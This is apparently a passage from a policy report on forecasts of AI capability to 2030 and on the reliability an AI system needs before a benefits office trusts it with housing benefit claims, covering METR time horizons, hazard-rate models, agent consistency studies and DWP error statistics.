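The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has no scenario in which AI progress stalls. Even its lowest capability score describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. Its slowest trajectory resembles the "progress slows" scenario, with systems that match a competent human assistant at clearly defined tasks but remain worse at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive judgements about values. On the middle trajectory, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. On the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

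The Government Office for Science built five scenarios on these three trajectories, again without assigning likelihoods. Two of them, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", have the same capability score. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, for legal and social reasons and because computing power is scarce. In the other, employers give agents whole projects and people override them less and less. The office left UK government intervention out of all five scenarios so that departments could test policies against them. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, treating high capability as a baseline and concentrating on how the health system would use it.

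In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) adopt the four OECD scenarios and find little expert agreement on which is most likely. They expect AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend holds. Their figure is lower than the OECD's 24 days mainly because they require an 80% success rate rather than 50%. They also warn that the test tasks leave out many of the complications of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination with others.

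Their most useful point for a public body is that deployment can lag years behind research. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and staff training. If benefits offices took as long, the systems they used in 2030 would have capabilities that researchers had shown between 2025 and 2027. The delay may be shorter for a tool that drafts letters, because an office can replace its underlying model in an afternoon. For anything that affects an award, though, the forecasts for 2027 may matter more than those for 2030.

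### Whether developers can keep increasing what they put in

The argument that progress will continue has three premises. The first is that developers can keep increasing computing power, data and spending. The second is that these increases will keep producing more capable systems. The third is that what models learn about reasoning from problems with checkable answers will carry over to problems without them. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the third.

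The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. They cite estimates that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 without running out of chips or energy. They also write that training computation could grow 125-fold by 2030 before reaching hard limits, but five more years at the recent rate would multiply it by about 3,000. Unless the estimates start from different models, the recent rate cannot last the whole period.

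Hobbs and colleagues expect electricity to be the first limit that matters, around 2030. If the present trend continues, a training run might then need about 6 gigawatts, while all the data centres in the United States use around 20. A developer can spread a run over several sites, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model, so that no single power grid has to carry the whole load. This makes the growth technically possible, but somebody still has to build and pay for the power stations.

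Funding for larger training runs is less certain. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million and expect the next generation to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If AI products do not earn enough, companies may cut spending sharply. In one British scenario, a market correction in 2028 slows the industry. So far, spending has exceeded expectations. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five biggest American spenders will make $736 billion in capital expenditures over 2025 and 2026 combined. Tom's Hardware later reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

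Text is also running short. The public internet holds roughly 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and some models already train on nearly that much. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would grow almost a hundredfold in five years. Images and video could supply far more data, although a model usually learns less from a frame of video than from a paragraph. Developers also have models write their own training examples. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can discard wrong answers, but in areas where nobody can check the answers, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next.

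A different limit applies to training models to reason. OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in the computation it used for this between two models released four months apart, but growth that fast is possible only while reasoning takes a small share of all training computation. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that computation for reasoning training would catch up with the total in 2026 and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks developers have been using up gains they cannot repeat for long. In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. More efficient methods could offset some of the slowdown. The computation needed for a fixed level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but nobody knows whether that will continue,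 or how far it depended on ever more computation for experiments.

### Whether larger models are still worth it

Researchers call the relation between inputs and performance a scaling law. In its simplest form it is

L = k · C^(−α),

where L is the loss in predicting the next word, C is the training computation, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to past results. An influential early estimate by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020 put α at about 0.05. With that value, a developer who wants to halve the loss needs 2²⁰ times the computation, or about a million times as much. The 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4 would lower the loss by about 37%.

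Ord has pointed out how little loss falls as training compute increases, which is a serious objection for anyone who has to finance the training. One reply is that a small fall in average loss can make a large difference in use. Most words in a tenancy agreement are easy to predict, and a weak model already gets them right. Much of the remaining error is in harder predictions, such as the total at the foot of a rent account, which requires adding up the entries.

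The scaling law has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but it is a pattern in past results and may not continue. It also predicts a model's loss, which does not directly measure how useful the model is at work. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, improved about as much as the scaling laws would suggest, yet users did not prefer it to a cheaper and probably much smaller model, and OpenAI discontinued it. Critics took this as a sign that scaling had stopped producing worthwhile gains.

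Hobbs and colleagues found the evidence mixed. GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition where the older GPT-4o scored 42%, but it failed to win over users. Some of their experts suggested that most people never ask questions hard enough to reveal the difference. If so, a benefits office that mainly wants clear letters may gain little from the next model, while an office that audits landlords' accounts may gain a lot.

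Outsiders have also had to guess how large recent models are, which makes it hard to tell whether scaling failed or a company chose to build a cheaper model. Better evidence began to appear in late 2026. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretrained models has changed over time. Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely words to which the model has narrowed its prediction. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures too. Comparable figures from several companies would test the premise much more directly than users' preferences do.

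### Whether reasoning carries over to work that nobody can check

Bengio and colleagues note that most evidence for reasoning methods still comes from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagree about how far the skill extends to fields such as law. How far it extends matters more for government than the amount of electricity available, because public decisions often have no answer that a program can check.

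Two well-known critics think the difficulty is more fundamental than a lack of suitable exercises. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system has to learn how the world works, largely from sensory data, so that it can predict the effects of its actions. He objects to relying on language models rather than to deep learning, since he wants to train neural networks to build such world models.

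The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning is enough on its own. He has argued for years that neural networks do well near their training examples but fail unpredictably further away, and that reliable reasoning requires combining them with explicit symbols and rules. His 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall proved a poor forecast of what systems would soon be able to do, but his narrower point about unfamiliar cases has held up better. Hobbs and colleagues cite recent research in which models still show weaknesses in systematic reasoning on tasks unlike those in their training data, but also research in which models form and combine abstract concepts. Marcus would expect models to have trouble with an unusual household, for example.

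In one test that Hobbs and colleagues describe, expert graders compared AI and human work on digital tasks from 44 occupations, from industrial engineering to nursing. They rated the AI's work as good as or better than the person's 47.6% of the time. A program could not have marked most of these tasks, so some skill does carry over from tasks that a program can mark. But the people who set the tasks had specified them precisely, whereas staff in a benefits office, for example, can spend longer working out what a problem is than solving it.

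Developers may also find ways to check more kinds of work, such as training one model to judge another's answers. This would help if judging whether a reason for a late report is good is easier than coming up with a good one. Bengio and colleagues regard this approach as largely theoretical so far.

None of the critics' arguments rules out useful decision support. If LeCun is right, language models will fall short of a human official's general understanding, but they could still compare a lease with a claim form. Marcus's preferred design resembles an agent that calls a hand-coded benefit calculator. The dispute about whether progress will plateau therefore matters most for the claims in "progress continues" about AI doing long tasks with little supervision.

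### METR's series and the doubling time

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 and its later updates report that the 50% horizon for software tasks rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could only report a horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers higher values unreliable because its test set has too few tasks of that length. METR also made a correction that month that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

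The doubling time depends on which part of the series one uses. It is about seven months over the whole record from 2019, and 89 days from 2024 onwards in METR's January data. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of advanced AI, gives estimates between these two. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Over four years, these differences in doubling time compound into very large differences in the forecast. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each rate until June 2030, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

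| Doubling time | Doublings by June 2030 | Resulting horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.4 | About 1 working year |
| 4.5 months | 11.6 | About 18 working years |
| 4 months | 13 | About 49 working years |
| 89 days | 17.8 | More than 1,300 working years |

Nobody has a set of software tasks that take one person 1,300 years, so the last row cannot forecast any measurement. It mainly shows that continuing the fastest trend unchanged stops making sense well before 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would mean that AI had automated programming. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies.

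Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that automatically marked tests select for clear-cut tasks. He points to data on actual work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI managed were much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI could complete at a stricter success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than extending METR's curve would suggest. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, so his evidence covers only part of the frontier. It is still closer to office work than METR's tests are, and an agency should give it more weight than another doubling on METR's curve.

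### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

Unlike the official scenarios, some forecasts give a probability or a date. These forecasts usually concern different milestones, so differences in definition explain much of their apparent disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues report that the experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model has presumably also passed the 75% forecast for 2030 on the easier undergraduate-level problems.

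The same panel is much more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could be excellent at housing benefit work in 2030 and still fall far short of AGI.

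In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028 and the "first general AI system" by October 2032. The first milestone requires a single system to pass several tests, including holding a conversation, solving school mathematics problems and playing an old video game. The second also requires tasks such as assembling a model car from instructions. Some of the four-year gap is therefore due to robotics, which a benefits office doesn't need for making decisions.

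The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates because it forecasts when AI will take over AI development. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In November the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace a company's best human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

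The group changed its mind because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, which is a wide range for so large a revision. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the group moved in the right direction, but he puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting.

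Recent AI progress gives some support to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and experts somewhat less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. However, eighteen months of unusually fast progress would make almost any bold forecaster look good, even if progress then plateaued.

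### Which scenario late 2026 resembles

In software, the "progress stalls" scenario for 2030 is already wrong, because it allowed a horizon of four hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February 2026. Under "progress continues", the horizon would have reached twelve hours between October 2026 and March 2027, depending on whether the starting point is 217 or 137 minutes. Actual progress was therefore roughly eight to thirteen months ahead of that scenario, though the comparison is only approximate because METR changed its task set in the meantime.

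AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. According to Zvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. If the result stands, it would fit the "progress accelerates" scenario. But results are easiest to check in mathematics, so this one is weak evidence of how a model would handle decisions that are harder to check, such as whether to accept a tenant's excuse.

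Everyday usefulness has not kept pace. Zvi, in *AI #197*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in early December, has become more intelligent but less useful in many respects. That is one user's judgement, but it fits Naam's data from inside the companies. For messy office work, late 2026 seems to fall somewhere between "progress slows" and "progress continues". The evidence is too thin to place it more exactly, and no one has yet measured a time horizon for deciding benefit claims.

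Deliberate policy could also slow progress, as Hobbs and colleagues note, and by the end of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for laws to pace the development of the most advanced systems. A pause would affect the newest models first and a benefits office much later, if at all, because the office would still be learning to use the models it already had.

An agency planning for 2030 can therefore treat "progress slows" as a cautious assumption and "progress continues" as a realistic one. Even the cautious assumption includes an assistant that can do the equivalent of a day's work on a tenant's file and give the officer a draft. The faster scenario mainly adds work that the officer would not see until it was finished, and its central estimate is that the system would succeed at that work half the time.

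## How reliable a system must be before it is trusted with a task

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for a benefits office. If the office gives an AI system four hundred reported income changes, each at the system's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), it should expect about two hundred wrong results without knowing which ones. Researchers use the 50% rate mainly because a test can estimate it more robustly than any other (Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*), not to recommend when to hand over work.

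An unreliable system can still be useful if its work is easy to check. Suppose an officer needs w minutes to do a task and c minutes to check a result, and redoes every task that the system got wrong. If the system succeeds with probability p, each task takes her c + (1 − p) · w minutes on average, so she saves time only when p > c/w. This assumes that she never misses an error. If the system succeeds 50% of the time, checking must take less than half as long as doing the task. A programmer can often check code that quickly by running a test. But to check whether a system has understood a bank statement, the officer more or less has to read it herself.

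Accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, is only part of its reliability. The size of its worst error also matters. Two systems that assess tenants' claims for help with rent may both get 95% right, but one makes errors of a few pence while the other stops a family's rent payments. A system should also be consistent, giving the same award to two tenants in the same position, or to one tenant whose claim the office processes twice. Finally, it should be calibrated, which means its stated confidence should match how often it is right.

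### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord's 2025 model offers a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to the higher success rates that an office needs. It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes are those a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

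To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate r, set S(t) equal to r and solve for t:

t = T50 · log₂(1/r).

The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.99) is about 0.0145. The 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth of the 50% horizon.

The model treats a long task as a series of steps, all of which the agent must get right. If a housing claim has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets the whole claim right only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). This assumes that the agent doesn't notice and repair its own mistakes, which people may be better at doing. In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. If the risk of failure had stayed constant over time, success would have been about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was above 20%. Ord notes that combining people of different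 ability in one curve could produce the same pattern.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon (T50) of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If T50 is 16 hours and the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon is 16 × 0.0145 = 0.23 hours, or about 14 minutes. That might be long enough to read a few payslips and update a tenant's income, but not to handle a disputed claim. By May 2030, the 99% horizon would be about 4 hours if T50 doubled every year, 27 hours if it doubled every seven months and 950 hours if it doubled every four months. These figures illustrate the formula and are not a forecast. They also assume that the doubling continues and that claims resemble METR's software tasks.

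### Why the choice of curve matters

For the same model, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 16 × log₂(1.25), or about 5.2 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The agent therefore seems to fail more often on shorter tasks than a constant hazard allows. This is a weaker test than it looks, because METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. It reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, as a member of its team explains in the discussion of Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

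That curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the form p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) that METR uses for its horizons. If h is 16 hours and the success rate on a 3.1-hour task is 80%, then (3.1/16)^b = 0.25, so b is about 0.84. A 99% success rate requires (t/h)^b = 1/99, which gives a horizon of 16 × 99^(−1/0.84) hours, or about 4 minutes instead of 14.

Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull curve that engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

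S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, failure becomes less likely per minute as the task goes on. Hamilton found k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve fitted seven of the language models better and the logistic curve fitted another seven better. A Weibull curve through the two points for Mythos Preview has a k of 0.69. The table gives the horizons that follow from each curve.

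| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic in log time | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the data cannot show which curve is right. The 99% horizon he reports for the Weibull curve is a twentieth as long as the one for the logistic curve. The gap in the table is smaller because both of its curves must pass through the same 80% point.

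The curves differ so much because almost all the information for fitting them comes from the middle of the range of success rates. When an agent succeeds on 20% to 80% of tasks, a modest test produces many successes and failures, and any sensible curve has to pass close to the observed rates. At 99%, the result depends on rare failures. A tester needs about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05), and METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

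Extrapolation can make a better result look worse. If the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview were 24 hours instead of 16, and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the logistic curve would be flatter. The extrapolated 99% horizon would then fall from about 4 minutes to less than 2, even though the agent's performance on short tasks had not changed.

Error rates are more useful to an office than horizons. On a task that takes a person half an hour, the constant-hazard curve implies about 21 failures in 1,000, the logistic curve 51 and the Weibull curve 61. An office can use its own files to check whether the system makes mistakes in 2% or 6% of cases.

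### What task length leaves out

The time a person needs is also a poor guide to how hard a short task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems using a flexible curve. They found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes, the range that matters for much routine casework. A ten-minute claim may therefore be about as hard for a system as a twenty-minute one, so the office would gain little by giving the system only the shorter claims.

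Tasks of equal length also differ greatly in difficulty, so the 80% horizon depends on how it is defined. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. METR's figure for what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random, because very hard ones pull down the average success rate. An office has to take claims as they come, so it needs the figure for random tasks. The 5-minute figure may well be too low, however. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

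Differences between tasks could also explain Hamilton's declining hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the overall hazard can seem to decline even when each task's hazard is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on awkward claims and 16 hours on simple ones. It fails most of the awkward claims early, so nearly all the claims still going well after several hours are simple, and the average hazard falls even though each claim's hazard stays constant.

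Zhao separates the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In METR's data, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao found no evidence of a declining hazard in the main analyses. For five leading models in METR's older data, the hazard seemed to rise as a task went on, though that result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. In the newer data, the sign of a rising hazard disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. Until somebody tests agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task, an office should not assume that an agent's hazard has fallen by the time it is halfway through a long claim.

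METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon for software work would correspond to 10 to 24 minutes for screen-based work. The gap may have narrowed since METR measured it, but many benefits offices still run on old software that an agent could use only by clicking through its screens.

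Unlike METR, an office already has thousands of decided claims of exactly the kind it wants to automate. It can run a system on 3,000 of them and measure the failure rate instead of estimating it from a curve. Somebody must recheck the old decisions first, because otherwise the system will be marked wrong wherever it was right and the officer was wrong.

### Agents that do a task five times

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The Princeton team ran two benchmarks on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only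 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent did every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail, and they asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. To measure consistency, they took the agent's success rate p on each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five.

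Over two years of new models, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones. Many agents coped well with a broken tool but did worse when someone reworded an instruction. A benefits office would soon notice this, because tenants describe a change of income in many different ways.

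Calibration improved noticeably, but a well-calibrated system can still be unable to pick out its own mistakes. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which claims an officer should read. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a success gets higher confidence than a failure. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

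The size of errors was more encouraging. Recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is discouraging for anyone who wants an agent to calculate housing benefit without a hand-coded calculator. The researchers leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Aviation regulators similarly set a separate target for catastrophic failures, aiming for no more than one in a billion flight hours.

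The study covers two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, and it used a language model to judge rule violations. It includes only 26 airline tasks, so small differences between models mean little. These limits do not easily explain its main finding, however, because two years is a long time in AI and the same models became far more accurate over that period.

### Whole projects

A complete job is a harder test than a task with precise instructions and automatic grading. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The score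 is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index began in October 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports later scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the 16.1% score to July 2026. The best score rose more than sixfold in nine months, but the best agent still failed about five projects in six.

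Under Ord's model, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours would complete about a third of 25-hour tasks. The lower score on the index probably reflects its many visual projects and the difference between passing a test and satisfying a client. Neither figure can be applied directly to housing benefit, which requires no 3D modelling. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not mean full automation of a profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

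Written work is closer to what a benefits office does. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) draws on more than 60,000 ratings in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If that holds for casework, an office that repeats the same test every few months should be able to tell in advance when AI's error rate is nearing an acceptable level.

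### Checking, repeating and abstaining

An office can make a system's results more reliable without a better model. The simplest way is to check the output against something the model did not produce. A hand-coded calculator can recompute the award, and the tax authority's records can confirm a wage. Such checks work for facts and arithmetic but not for questions of judgement.

The office can also run the system several times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right in

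0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of cases, and a majority of five in about 99.1%. Each extra run costs only computation, so this looks like a cheap way to buy reliability.

But the errors may not be independent. Suppose the system misunderstands the rule on lodgers and so gets the same 8% of claims wrong every time, and makes random slips on another 2%. Taking the majority answer from three runs corrects nearly all the slips but none of the lodger claims, so accuracy rises only from 90% to about 92%. More runs would hardly help, and they would agree on every lodger claim, which might falsely reassure an officer who took agreement as a sign of correctness. In METR's data, 83% of results were unanimous, which suggests that a good part of the agents' failures also repeat from run to run.

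A model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same public text, so two of them may well share a popular misunderstanding about lodgers, even when one is reviewing the other's work. A second opinion is most useful when it relies on different evidence, such as a phone call to the employer.

Shared errors also change who gets hurt. An officer who misreads the lodger rule affects only her own cases until a colleague notices, but if every office uses a system with the same misreading, it affects every household with a lodger in the country at once, even if the system makes fewer mistakes overall than the officers did. But a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct. If it affects 1% of claims, a random audit of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim, and one correction can then fix the rest. Offices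 need such audits even when the system's average accuracy is excellent.

Abstaining means that the system passes a case to an officer instead of answering. How much this helps depends on discrimination, which is how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 claims right and passes 200 to an officer. If its confidence is uninformative, those 200 will contain about 20 of the 100 errors, and the remaining 800 claims will be no more accurate than before. If its confidence is good enough to put 80 of the errors among the 200, accuracy on the other 800 rises to 97.5%. The GAIA results are therefore a practical problem, because a confidence threshold for passing on cases is of little use if failures get as much confidence as successes.

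Even good confidence scores will not catch the lodger claims if the system misreads them with high confidence. The office can send whole categories of claims to officers, such as every household with a lodger, until it has tested the system on them. This reduces automation but limits the worst error. It also leaves officers with the hardest cases, and the time they need for these will determine how much the system saves.

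### How often officials are wrong

Demanding 99% accuracy makes sense only if the office knows how accurate its officers are. Britain has unusually good figures on the money involved in benefit errors. Each year specialists at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) check a sample of benefit claims, and the department applies the error rates to its total spending. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* separates fraud and claimants' mistakes from official error, which covers processing mistakes and delays by DWP, a local authority or the tax authority.

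Benefit overpayments were £9.9 billion in 2025–26, or 3.2% of spending, according to a ministerial statement of May 2026 reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points of this, claimants' mistakes for 0.6 and official error for 0.4. Underpayments were also 0.4% of spending, all of which DWP classes as official error. Benefit spending was £311.2 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026), so official error caused about £1.2 billion in overpayments and about the same amount in underpayments.

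These figures are shares of money, not of decisions, so they don't show that officials get more than 99% of decisions right. If one claim in twenty were wrong by an average of a tenth of its value, the error would be only 0.5% of spending. Much of the total is also State Pension, which continues from month to month without a new decision. Officers' accuracy on new or changed housing claims could therefore be well below 99%, and a system that made mistakes in 3% of such claims might be better or worse than they are.

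Software already calculates many awards, so the official error figures include its faults as well as staff mistakes, such as typing in the wrong rent. The underpayment figure leaves out money that claimants missed because of their own mistakes, which DWP has reported separately since 2023–24. A system that spotted claimants' mistakes could help tenants a great deal without changing the official error rate.

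Not everyone accepts existing practice as the standard. Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports that Members of Parliament have told DWP to take official error as seriously as fraud, since reducing it is largely within the department's control. An agency could reasonably adopt a system that only matches its officers on average if the system is much faster and its worst errors are no larger. It would have less reason to do so if the average were the same but the system's errors led a few families to lose their homes.

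The comparison is feasible because the specialists who already check claims could check some that officers decided and some that a system decided, without knowing which were which. They would need about 1,500 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to record the size and direction of each error, because a system that underpaid more tenants and overpaid fewer could leave the total number of errors unchanged.

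## Preparing files and applying rules to cases

Documents and law largely determine the outcome of many benefits claims. Two officers with the same papers and regulations should reach the same award, and an auditor can check afterwards whether they did. A benefits office can therefore measure an AI system's mistakes on these claims more easily than is possible in most public work, which makes them a likely place for AI to take on a large share of the tasks by 2030.

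Suppose a tenant claims housing benefit in Britain. Her file contains a tenancy agreement, three payslips and a bank statement showing a monthly payment of £433 from a J. Ward. The benefits office has to extract the facts, find the rules, apply them, draft reasons for its decision and answer her questions.

### Extracting the facts

A language model can turn a payslip into a row of figures in seconds. If it misreads a digit, the mistake often shows, because gross pay minus deductions has to equal net pay. A few lines of ordinary code can check this on every payslip and send any that fail to an officer.

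The payments from Ward are harder to interpret because nothing on the statement explains them. They could be rent from a lodger, repayment of a loan or a partner's share of the bills, and the award depends on which they are. A model may record Ward as a lodger because that is the most common explanation. The office can reduce this risk by making the model cite a page for every fact and enter "unknown" when it can't. In this case, the model should produce a question for the tenant about what the payments are for.

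In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that all the models whose failures they analysed sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and that Gemini and Grok often ignored the files supplied with a task. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better, but a tenant's file never comes with directions for finding the relevant data.

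The test also supplied few files per task. According to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), half of the public GDPval tasks come with one reference file or none. The paper adds 83 new tasks with a median of six files each, which is closer to the tenant's five documents, but its results cover only the older tasks.

### Finding the rule

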